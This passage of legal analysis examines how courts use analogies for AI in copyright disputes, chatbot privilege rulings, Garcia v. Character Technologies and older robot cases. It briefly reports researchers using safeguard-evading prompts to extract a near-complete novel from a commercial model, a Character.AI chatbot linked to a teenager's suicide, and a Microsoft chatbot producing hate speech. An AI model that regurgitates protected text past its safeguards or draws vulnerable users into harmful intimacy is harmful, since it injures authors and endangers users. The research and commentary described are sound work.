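Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison as an "inapt analogy" in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, over Meta's Llama models. In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he argued that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He called the resulting harm market dilution. He wrote that AI-generated books probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie's work, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting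 noticed.

The factual difference between teaching pupils and training a model is speed and scale. A teacher with thirty pupils may produce one novelist, who then needs a year or more for each book. A developer trains a model once and can sell its abilities to millions of people the same week. The schoolchildren comparison leaves this out, so it meets the first condition for distortion.

It probably doesn't meet the third. Alsup had already assumed an explosion of competing books. He dismissed it because he thought the Copyright Act does not protect authors from competition by works that don't copy theirs, and on that principle a million new novels are as lawful as one. Chhabria thought that losing sales to works made with the help of the authors' own expression was exactly the harm copyright exists to prevent. Telling Alsup how fast a model writes would not have changed his ruling unless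 he had also changed his principle. The classroom analogy did make the principle easier to accept, though, since hardly anyone wants to protect novelists from schoolchildren. A judge who had compared the model to a factory might have felt obliged to defend the principle at greater length.

Chhabria's analysis used scale both for and against Meta. Law professors supporting the authors had argued that a model training on a book is like a human reading one, so the copying had the same purpose as the book. He answered that predicting missing words billions or trillions of times "is not how a human reads a book". (Llama predicts the next token, not a missing word, but the difference did not affect his reasoning.) He added that a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, while Meta had built a tool that anyone could use to create new work. That reach favored Meta on the purpose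 factor, but on the market factor it made the tool dangerous to authors.

### Why both companies won on training

Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta, because the authors had not proved what he believed. He wrote that his discussion of dilution rested largely on a "general understanding" of generative AI, and that courts must decide cases on the parties' evidence. The authors had left dilution out of their complaint. When Meta pointed to the lack of evidence of lost sales, the authors offered part of an expert's report that mentioned AI-generated books appearing on Amazon.

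Chhabria said the authors had not shown that Llama could write such books, that the books on Amazon competed with theirs, or how many sales they might lose. They also had not compared the threat with that from a model trained without copyrighted books. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria conceded that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality".

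The judge in *Kadrey* therefore didn't base the result on his own picture of AI, but he still included it in the opinion. He predicted that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances". Later plaintiffs can quote that prediction, even though no evidence in the case supported it.

Both judges also rejected the argument that the companies had deprived authors of license fees for training. Chhabria pointed out that the argument is circular, because anyone who makes a fair use avoids paying a fee that the author could claim as a loss.

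Neither group of authors had shown that a model was giving its users substantial parts of their books. The authors in *Bartz* did not allege it. In *Kadrey*, experts for both sides used prompts designed to make Llama reproduce the authors' books. Neither side could get more than 50 tokens from any book, and the authors' expert got that many in only 60 percent of tests with the model most prone to reproducing text.

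Alsup held that training was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*. Comparing the model to a human reader did not help Anthropic defend the pirated library, because human readers must also get their books lawfully.

### The judge who thought of a sculptor

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is older than both cases and concerns a different kind of system. Ross, a startup, made a search engine for lawyers. A user typed a question in plain language, and the program returned passages from a database of about ten million court opinions, without generating any text of its own.

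To train Ross's model, a contractor wrote roughly 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labeled by how well they answered the question. Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short statements of legal points that editors at the legal research service Westlaw add to opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had refused to license its content to Ross.

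In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left the main questions to a jury, including whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright. He thought this depended on how much their wording overlapped with the public-domain judicial opinions. Then he studied the materials again, postponed the trial and reversed himself. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the originality of each headnote became clear "once I analogized the lawyer's editorial judgment to that of a sculptor". A sculptor who decides what to cut away from a block of marble owns the copyright in the sculpture, even though the block itself can't be copyrighted. By the same reasoning, an editor who picks one sentence out of a long opinion has made something original.

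Judges seldom say as plainly as Bibas did that an analogy changed their minds. His comparison of a headnote editor to a sculptor is strained when a headnote repeats the court's sentence word for word. A sculptor can carve any number of figures from the same block, but Westlaw told its editors to generally follow the court's language. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) makes a related complaint about merger, the rule that copyright doesn't cover wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. But Bibas left the verbatim headnotes out of his finding of infringement, so the ruling didn't depend on the weakest part of the comparison.

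To decide whether the contractor had copied at all, Bibas relied partly on a report by Ross's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross. He then compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the court opinions, one by one, and found obvious copying in 2,243. The next step was to decide whether an ordinary user of the product would find the texts substantially similar, and Bibas wrote that as a lawyer and judge he was such a user. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz observed that he "did not need an expert" to find the questions similar to the headnotes, which is true of this second step. Relying on his own impression seems fair here, because the test is about how some sentences strike a user. His experience with Westlaw would have been a much poorer guide to how Ross's program worked.

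On appeal, Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, compared the machine to a pupil, telling the judges that Ross had taught it "how to think like a lawyer" (transcript of oral argument, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, 2026). Judge Bove had to ask several times what a customer would see that was different from Westlaw. Davies eventually said that for a user who wants to find a case, "at some level, they're the same". In Orin Kerr's terms, Davies was describing the system as an engineer would, while Bove was asking about it as a user.

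The appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the dispute seemed to concern the future of legal AI but was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She quoted *Whelan*, the same court's 1986 decision about the dental laboratory program, for the idea that old principles apply to new technology. Ross had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor with much the same purpose. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her description of the use as "minimally transformative at best".

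Calling the case ordinary did not distort the ruling. Montgomery-Reeves described the training process accurately and said outright that Ross's system was not generative. A later judge could still misread the decision as one about AI training in general. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, draws that wider lesson in its title. Before the argument, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) had listed reasons for caution: Ross's system generated nothing, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novelist. Alsup had already distinguished Bibas's ruling in *Bartz* because Ross's tool wrote nothing new.

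### Memory or archive?

The comparison with a pupil describes what happens to a text during training. Courts also have to decide what remains of the text in the finished model, and lawyers discuss this in the language of memory. Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, argues that most lawyers cannot grasp generative AI directly and so reason about it through metaphors. Smit says "learns" dominates the debate about training, "memorization" the debate about what models contain, and "tool" the debate about who can own the output. In the debate about what models contain, Smit asks whether they actually copy the works or "merely memorize or remember" them.

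For engineers, learning and copying can overlap, since a "memorized" text is one that the model can closely reproduce. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, warn that the everyday meaning of "memorized" causes confusion. The word sounds innocent because a person who learns a poem by heart has broken no law, but in the technical sense it describes what a copyright owner would want to prove.

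The workshop report gives other reasons to be careful with the word "memorize". An actor sets out to memorize a script, but training treats the passages a model memorizes the same as all the others. People also distinguish between memorizing something and happening to remember it, and this distinction doesn't exist for a model. Some people outside the field also use the word for imitation of an artist's style, which the researchers don't count when they measure memorization. "Learn" is a technical term too, and engineers who use it mostly don't mean that a model learns as a human does.

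The rival analogy compares a model to a compressed archive. An MP3 file looks nothing like a song, but software can rebuild the song from it, so people regard the file as a copy. The analogy fits the passages a model has memorized but fails for everything else, because an archive preserves whatever is put into it, while a model loses the wording of most of its training text.

Alsup used both pictures, the learning pupil and the copying machine, in one order. Because he was deciding the case before trial, he accepted the authors' claim that each model kept "compressed" copies of the books and could have reproduced them almost word for word. That was probably too generous to the authors. It made no difference, since he held that any copies inside the model served the same transformative purpose and that Anthropic's filtering software kept them from reaching the public.

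### Nine songs and no photographs

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions about model weights within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the weights for download there.

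Getty argued that the model's weights counted as an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have been unlawful. It did not claim that the weights held its photographs, so the experts both sides had called on how the model worked had little to argue about on this point. Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's theory on November 4, holding that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work and that the weights never had. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal.

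The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that simple requests to ChatGPT for the lyrics produced text that largely matched them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answered that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also said that users were responsible for what their prompts produced.

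The regional court ruled for GEMA on November 11. It compared the chatbot's answers with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that the texts were too long and complex to match by coincidence. It also cited research showing that people can extract training data from language models. The judges held that lyrics a machine can reproduce from a model's weights are a copy under German law, even if the weights hold them only as probabilities. The ruling was open to appeal.

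These decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce nine texts, while the claimant in London conceded that its pictures were not in the weights. The systems also differ. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on around two billion pictures, and the weights fill a few gigabytes. That is a couple of bytes per picture, too little for any compression method to store them all. Popular lyrics, by contrast, are short and appear on many websites, and repetition in the training data makes memorization much more likely.

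The Munich ruling doesn't meet the distortion test, because what the court believed about the nine songs was very probably true. The London ruling doesn't meet it either, given the evidence before the court. But the claim that weights store no pictures is slightly false as a general statement about image models. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data to generate 175 million images, and found about a hundred near-copies. A court that cited the London case for the rule that weights never contain copies would be adopting a mistake that Smith had no reason to examine.

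### How much do models memorize?

Researchers can now measure memorization book by book. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues split each book into short overlapping passages. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Because the method uses the model's probabilities, it can detect a memorized passage that the model might not produce in a handful of trials.

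The results varied enormously by book. One version of Llama, with 70 billion weights, had memorized about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce those passages at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case before Chhabria, the figure was 0.13 percent. The largest models had not memorized most of the books tested. Chhabria's finding was therefore probably right for Kadrey's novel, but it would have been badly wrong for J.K. Rowling's. Any general answer to whether "the model" contains "the books" will be false for some of them.

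In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, including Cooper, reported on attempts to extract books from commercial models that have safeguards against it. They used prompts that got around the safeguards and obtained nearly 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, almost word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four months before Alsup's order in *Bartz*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4 percent.

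Alsup had written that the software around Claude ensured that no infringing text ever reached users. That was false as a statement about every book and every user, and he relied repeatedly on the absence of infringing output. He also said that the authors "would have a different case" if the outputs infringed. This mistake comes closer to distortion than the schoolchildren analogy does. The third condition is still in doubt, because the study provides little evidence about the plaintiffs' own, less famous books, and because few ordinary readers would try its prompts. The mistake also didn't come from an analogy. The authors had not alleged any infringing output, so nobody had a reason to test for it in front of the judge.

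### The briefs in New York

Judge Sidney Stein will have to decide how much such tests should count in *In re OpenAI*, which combines suits by newspapers, authors and others in federal court in New York. The New York Times's 2023 complaint came with about a hundred examples of an OpenAI model reproducing long stretches of the newspaper's articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts to get them. The evidence on output is therefore already much fuller than in *Bartz*.

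In October 2026 the two sides were filing briefs on whether Stein should decide fair use without a trial. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), a proposed brief supporting neither side, argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by a model's output "under realistic conditions". Courts would then give little weight to a passage that only a determined researcher can extract. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, cites Cooper's book study. He also criticizes some of the metaphors used against OpenAI, calling "vague" the assertion that models "absorb" the expressive value of what they train on. He considers market dilution a speculative, collective harm that individual copyrights are poorly suited to address, but accepts that a less direct kind of substitution might count in some cases.

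The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, supports the plaintiffs. It denies in its brief that training is transformative at all and points to a growing list of deals in which AI companies pay for content, such as Amazon's deal with The New York Times. It also warns against treating *Bartz*, *Kadrey* or the Google book-scanning case as settling the matter, because fair use depends on the facts of each dispute.

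Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning in *Ross* to be tested almost immediately in the generative AI cases. If Stein agrees with Chhabria that dilution counts, he will need evidence about which readers and sales the plaintiffs are losing to machine-written text. If he agrees with Alsup, that evidence will matter only if the text copies the plaintiffs' work.

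## Is talking to a chatbot like talking to a person or using a tool?

On February 10, 2026, two federal judges decided whether one side in a case could see what the other had typed into a chatbot to prepare for the case. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors read 31 documents that Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had made with Claude. In Detroit, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti protected material that Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in an employment discrimination suit, had made with ChatGPT and similar programs. Patti wrote that such programs are "tools, not persons".

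### Privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It encourages clients to be frank, but it also keeps relevant evidence out of court, so judges read it narrowly. A client can lose the privilege by sharing the communication with an outsider, which lawyers call waiver, but there are exceptions for some outsiders. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that the privilege can extend to an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's affairs, much as an interpreter would.

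Work product is material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court first protected it in 1947, so that lawyers could prepare cases with some privacy from their opponents. This protection is harder to lose than the privilege. Showing a draft to a friend does not normally end it, because a party waives it only by disclosing the material to the opponent or in a way that makes the opponent likely to get it. The rules for civil cases also cover documents that a party prepares without a lawyer, though an opponent with a substantial need can sometimes obtain them.

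### Claude as a third party

Heppner had been chairman of GWG Holdings, and prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on the defenses he might raise. FBI agents seized the reports when they searched his home. His lawyers said he had put information they had given him into Claude, made the reports in order to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. They conceded they had not told him to use Claude.

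In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered whether attorney-client privilege covers conversations with Claude, a question he believed no American court had ruled on before. He thought the claim failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer, since a discussion of legal issues "between two non-attorneys" is not privileged. Some commentators had objected that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than having a conversation. Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, and that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", which nobody could have with Claude.

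On confidentiality, Rakoff cited Anthropic's privacy policy, which said the company collected what users typed and what Claude replied, used both for training, and could disclose data to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. He also cited a January 2026 ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations the company keeps in the normal course of business. He distinguished Heppner's reports from confidential notes a client might write for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with "a third-party, Claude".

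Rakoff found the purpose of the chats a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their helper, like the accountant in *Kovel*. Since Heppner had acted on his own, Rakoff asked whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, not whether he planned to show the results to his lawyers. Giving them the reports afterwards could not make the reports privileged. In a footnote, Rakoff added that any privileged information Heppner typed in had lost its protection when he shared it with Claude and Anthropic.

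The work product claim failed for a separate reason, which did not depend on what kind of thing Claude is. Under the precedents Rakoff followed, the doctrine protects what lawyers prepare or ask someone else to prepare. Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative, and his lawyers conceded that the reports did not reflect their strategy at the time.

### Claude's answer as evidence

Prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice and put its answer in evidence. The answer read in part, "I'm not a lawyer and can't provide formal legal advice or recommendations", and suggested seeing a qualified attorney. Rakoff cited this exhibit twice, first to show that Claude is not an attorney, which nobody disputed, and then to show that it disclaims giving legal advice.

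The answer is weak evidence for the second point because a model's reply depends on the wording of the question, the model's version and its developer's instructions. The same model may decline to give "formal legal advice" and then produce a detailed defense strategy for someone who asks for one. Heppner's prompts would have been better evidence of what he wanted. Prosecutors had agreed not to read them until the court ruled, but a judge can examine disputed documents in private. The exhibit probably did no harm, since Claude would still have failed Rakoff's first requirement even if it had offered legal advice.

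### Did the comparison decide the two cases?

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), the defendants requested all material about Warner's use of AI. Judge Patti held that the material was work product and that she had not waived the protection by typing it into ChatGPT. Waiver required disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and he did not regard programs like ChatGPT as persons, "even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes his warning that the opposite rule "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

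On one reading, the comparison decided both cases, because Rakoff treated the chatbot as a listener and Patti treated it as a drafting tool. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Point Counterpoint* (2026) lists the point about tools among Patti's reasons. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* argues instead that Patti applied the same principles to different facts. Heppner had lawyers and faced criminal charges, and Rakoff's precedents tied work product to lawyers. Warner had no lawyer, and the civil rules protect what a party prepares. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that Patti also did not address attorney-client privilege.

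Patti's best-known line was not essential to his ruling. If he had called ChatGPT a person instead of a tool, Warner would probably still have won, because telling a third person does not waive work product unless the opponent is likely to find out. A Colorado court reasoned this way in *Morgan v. V2X* in March 2026. According to *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026), the court accepted that using AI "technically" discloses information to a third party, but it protected a self-represented plaintiff's material because the information was very unlikely to reach his opponent without legal process.

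The choice of analogy matters more in *Heppner*. If Claude is like a notepad, the reports look like a client's notes for a lawyer, and it makes little sense to ask whether Heppner wanted advice from it. Rakoff's ruling on privilege would then depend on confidentiality. But his reasoning about confidentiality does not depend on Claude being like a person, because Anthropic is a third party whose employees might read what users type.

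Whether Anthropic's access should defeat the privilege is similar to the question in *Warshak*, where the provider could also read its customers' emails. The judges in that case distinguished companies that receive information for their own use, and training a model on users' conversations looks like such a use. But Anthropic does not train on conversations with some versions of Claude by default. Kemp, in *The First Federal AI Privilege Ruling Gets the Right Result*, accepts the outcome but criticizes Rakoff for relying on the broadest rights in the policy without checking which product Heppner used or what training settings he chose. Lawfare also agrees with the result but objects to making a defendant's ability to prepare a defense depend on a company's terms of service.

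### The "interlocutor" exchange

Bridget McCormack and Shlomo Klapper sharply criticized *Heppner* in *The Sedona Conference Journal* in April 2026. McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association and was chief justice of Michigan. Klapper (not the Klapper of the postcard case) founded a company that makes AI for courts. They argued that Rakoff had mistaken a program that predicts likely tokens for a partner in conversation.

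eDiscovery Today's *The Machine Isn’t the Interlocutor* (2026) summarizes the test they proposed. A court would ask whether the technology creates the risks that the rule about third parties is meant to prevent, namely that the recipient could testify, could have to produce the information, or could choose to reveal it. Nobody can depose Claude or serve it with a subpoena, and McCormack and Klapper say that it cannot decide to contact the government. (That holds for a chatbot that can only answer its user. An AI agent with an email account could write to anyone.) They also warned that Rakoff's reading of the privacy policy would endanger files in Google Drive and email sent through Outlook, since those providers reserve similar rights.

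Their test gives a different answer for the company than for the model. Anthropic's employees can testify, a court can order the company to produce records, and its policy lets it disclose some data without an order. In *United States v. Kim*, in June 2026, a New York judge rejected a privilege-based challenge to a warrant to OpenAI for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts. But Google can also receive a warrant for Google Drive files, and that does not make them any less privileged. So the test leaves open whether chatbot companies differ from other cloud services in a way that matters.

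Langan and colleagues think a chatbot might repeat what a user tells it. Langan is a law clerk to a federal judge in New York, and his co-authors were interns there. Their reply cites research on memorization and points out that companies may train models on users' conversations, so a later model could in theory repeat a distinctive sentence from one person's chat to somebody else. They concede that the risk may be tiny, and it probably is for a sentence that appears only once in the training data. Their argument is stronger for chatbots that remember earlier conversations, because those can repeat what a user told them. Their appeal to the dictionary is less convincing, since the definition they quote begins with "a person".

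Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that whether a chatbot is a tool or a person is the wrong question. Clients use chatbots to acquire expertise as well as to organize their thoughts, so a chatbot is more than a notepad. But the law already protects conversations with human helpers who are "necessary, or at least highly useful" for getting advice from a lawyer. *Kovel* made no distinction between an interpreter the client brings and one the lawyer hires. If a client can choose the interpreter, Rakoff gave too much weight to the fact that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude.

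They also reject the critics' claim that privileged information stays privileged wherever the client puts it. Suppose a client tells a lawyer "I robbed the bank" and writes the same thing in a diary. The conversation remains privileged, but police who find the diary can read the confession. Heppner therefore had to show that the chats themselves were privileged. Roth and Wexler think Rakoff was wrong to require a lawyer's involvement for work product protection, because the federal rules mention documents made by the defendant. But Rakoff had considered the criminal rule and found that it applied only to pretrial discovery, whereas agents had seized these reports under a warrant. Langan and colleagues add that he was following appeals court precedent.

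*Heppner* probably does not meet the distortion test. Calling Claude a third party misleadingly implies that the program itself received a confidence, and Rakoff relied on that idea to some extent. An accurate description would have named Anthropic as the third party and mentioned that the program gives users analysis as well as a place to write. That would have required better reasoning about privilege, but not necessarily a different result. Roth and Wexler themselves say their test might not have changed the outcome, because a fuller record could have shown that Heppner's lawyers did not need the chats to help him.

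The appeals court in New York may get to consider the question. A jury convicted Heppner in May 2026, and in October the trial court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date. He plans to appeal, according to Kelly (2026) in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*. The judges could avoid the question if they find that the reports made no difference to the verdict.

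### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

Unlike *Heppner* and *Warner*, which were mainly about what people write to a chatbot, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was about a chatbot's replies. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

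Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. It relied on cases in which courts had refused to hold artists and publishers liable for a suicide, such as a 1988 California decision about an Ozzy Osbourne song. It also compared the app to video games. The Supreme Court had held in 2011 that games are protected speech, partly because they communicate ideas through characters and dialogue, as books and plays do. Players have long talked to computer-controlled characters, and on this view a chatbot is a more flexible one.

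In May 2025 Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but that right helps only if the chatbot's output is speech. She wrote that it mattered how Character.AI resembled the protected media, not simply whether it did. The defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that stage of the case. In Sunstein's terms, the company had listed shared features without giving the principle that made them relevant. One difference is that a scriptwriter usually writes what a game character says, while nobody at Character Technologies wrote or approved the sentences that Setzer read.

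The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, supported the company's request for an immediate appeal. In 2023, the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson had argued that an AI program has no rights of its own, but that its developers express themselves through their design choices and its users have a right to read its output. The law professor Peter Salib disagreed in 2024, arguing that the output is not protected speech because no human is communicating those particular words.

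Conway's phrase "strung together" fits the way a model produces text, but it leaves out the developers who train the model and the users who write descriptions of Character.AI's characters. Even so, *Garcia* does not meet the distortion test. Conway held only that the defendants had not yet shown that chatbot output is speech. Both sides could have cited a fuller account of training, since it shows that people influence the output but do not choose the words.

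Conway also allowed Garcia's product liability claims to go ahead. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, but courts generally don't apply this rule to the ideas in a book. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to an encyclopedia of mushrooms after readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms. But the judges accepted that an aeronautical chart can be a product, because a pilot uses it like a compass. Conway made a similar division within a single app, treating Character.AI as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not so far as they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

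That division between design and expression may be hard to maintain at trial. Garcia complained that the company had designed its chatbots to seem like real people, and a chatbot seems like a person mainly because of what it writes. No jury had to separate the two, because Garcia and several other families who had sued agreed in January 2026 to settle with the defendants. The settlement also meant that no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which does not bind other judges.

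## Do courts think software can act by itself?

When Judge Patti called chatbots "tools, not persons" in *Warner*, he was repeating an old idea about machines. The law professor Ryan Calo traced it through American cases back to the 1940s and 1950s. He concluded that judges usually picture a robot as a machine that does exactly what somebody tells it to do, and that this picture is out of date.

For *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016), Calo and his assistants reviewed state and federal cases spanning more than fifty years and picked nine for close study. Some were disputes about an actual robot, while in others a judge had used the word to describe a person. In a second study, Calo looked for more cases in which judges called people robots. He searched Westlaw's headnotes for "robot" and related words, then discarded every case about a real robot. He conceded that headnotes are an imperfect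 guide because judges don't write them.

Neither study can show how common the belief is. Calo's team chose the nine cases because the decisions were especially confounding or interesting, according to a press account on the website of Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School. But the cases show how a belief about machines gets into a ruling, and whether it was true at the time.

### Toys, a game show and a mechanical band

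In some of the cases, courts had to decide whether toy robots represented something "animate" and whether they qualified for a special lower tariff on dolls. These questions were about what a robot depicts, so the courts didn't have to decide what it could do. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* notes that in several of the nine cases the courts relied on dictionary definitions of "robot". A dictionary is a sensible place to look up what a word in a tariff means, but it is poor evidence of how a machine works.

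Vanna White, who turned the letters on the television game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sued Samsung for using her identity in an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a similar game board. In *White v. Samsung*, a federal appeals court let the claim go ahead. Slate's *What the History of Robotics Law Says About Its Future* (2016) quotes the dissenting judge's objection that one was Vanna White and "the other is a robot", so nobody could confuse them. That was true, but the majority only needed to find that the picture made people think of her.

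A Maryland case dealt more directly with what a machine can do. The state taxed food sold where customers could watch a performance, and Chuck E. Cheese restaurants had life-size mechanical puppets that danced and sang. In 1987 an appeals court held that the puppets did not perform. It compared them to an "embellished jukebox" and said a pre-programmed robot left "no room for spontaneous human flaw". This described the puppets accurately, so the ruling doesn't meet the distortion test. But the court combined two requirements, that a performer be spontaneous and that it be human. A program that improvises music today may be spontaneous, but it isn't human, and the court didn't say which requirement matters.

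In 1989 a court had to decide whether a salvage team possessed a shipwreck, the *S.S. Central America*, that lay too deep for divers. The team had used a remotely operated submarine to film the wreck and handle objects. The court treated the submarine as an extension of the people controlling it and held that using it was as good as being there. Courts later developed a four-part test for "telepossession", according to *Robots in American Law* (2016), the Strauss Center's summary of a talk by Calo. Calo thinks newer submarines, which explore without explicit directions, will make the test harder to apply. That seems right for a submarine that finds a wreck before anyone on the ship knows about it. But possession also depends on who controls the site afterwards, and a team could still establish that control.

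### When a judge calls a person a robot

In *Frye v. Baskin* (1950), a Missouri boy named John let his date, Kathryn, drive his father's Jeep although she did not know how. John told her to turn one way, then changed his mind, and she crashed. His father sued her. The appeals court upheld a verdict in her favor, comparing her to "a robot or an automaton" that turned when John told it to, and said that if anyone was negligent, it was John. The comparison helped Kathryn win, but she was holding the wheel and could presumably have refused to drive. Calo doubts that a judge in 1950 would have written the same about a young man driving with a female companion.

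Judges have also disbelieved witnesses for sounding robotic. Calo found that nearly all of these witnesses were immigrants, most of them apparently seeking asylum. Someone who testifies through an interpreter or in a second language may sound rehearsed even when telling the truth.

Uses like these show what judges mean by the word "robot". They are weaker evidence of what judges would believe about a real machine after hearing from an engineer. Calo accepts that many judges who get a robotics case won't have thought much about the technology beforehand. When courts ruled on real robots, such as the puppets and the submarine, they mostly understood the machines correctly.

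### Two opposite mistakes

Calo is mainly concerned with newer machines that behave in ways their programmers did not anticipate. He calls such behavior "emergent" rather than "autonomous" because he thinks "autonomous" suggests an intention that robots lack. Amazon's warehouse robots, for example, rearranged goods according to what customers bought together, so a children's toothpaste might end up next to a Harry Potter book without anyone deciding to put it there. In 2016, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter began to produce hate speech, which surprised the company.

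Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, warned against the opposite mistake, the idea that robots are "just like people", which they called the android fallacy. A judge commits it by treating a machine differently under the law merely because it looks or talks like a person. Richards and Smart wanted courts to treat robots as tools, however lifelike. Kate Darling of MIT has argued that courts may someday need to recognize that people respond to lifelike machines differently from other objects. A court could do this without committing the fallacy, because its finding would be about how people respond to the machine.

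A judge who knows that a program has no mind may wrongly conclude that it can't surprise the people who made it. A judge who sees it do something surprising may wrongly conclude that it has a mind. To avoid both errors, it helps to ask three questions separately:

1. Did the system choose the act? It did, in a sense that requires no mind, if its own calculations selected the act and no person had specified it.
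2. Did anyone foresee the act, or should they have? Courts usually ask only about the general kind of harm. Calo's example is a mink farmer who sued a company because its blasting had frightened the animals into eating their young. The farmer lost, because this was not the sort of danger people expect from explosives.
3. Who should pay? The law often makes people pay for things they neither chose nor foresaw, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless driving.

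In *Bowman*, the soybean case, the Supreme Court similarly attributed the copying to the farmer who had arranged it, even though the plant made the copies.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The fullest judicial discussion of what a program "knows" is in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software based its prices on other orders on the exchange. To keep it working when there were none, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of the currency Ether it sold, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

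In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its own programs, which supplied most of the orders on the exchange, so orders ran low. Quoine's system then wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether could not repay their loans. It automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 Ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

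Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side actually knows of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

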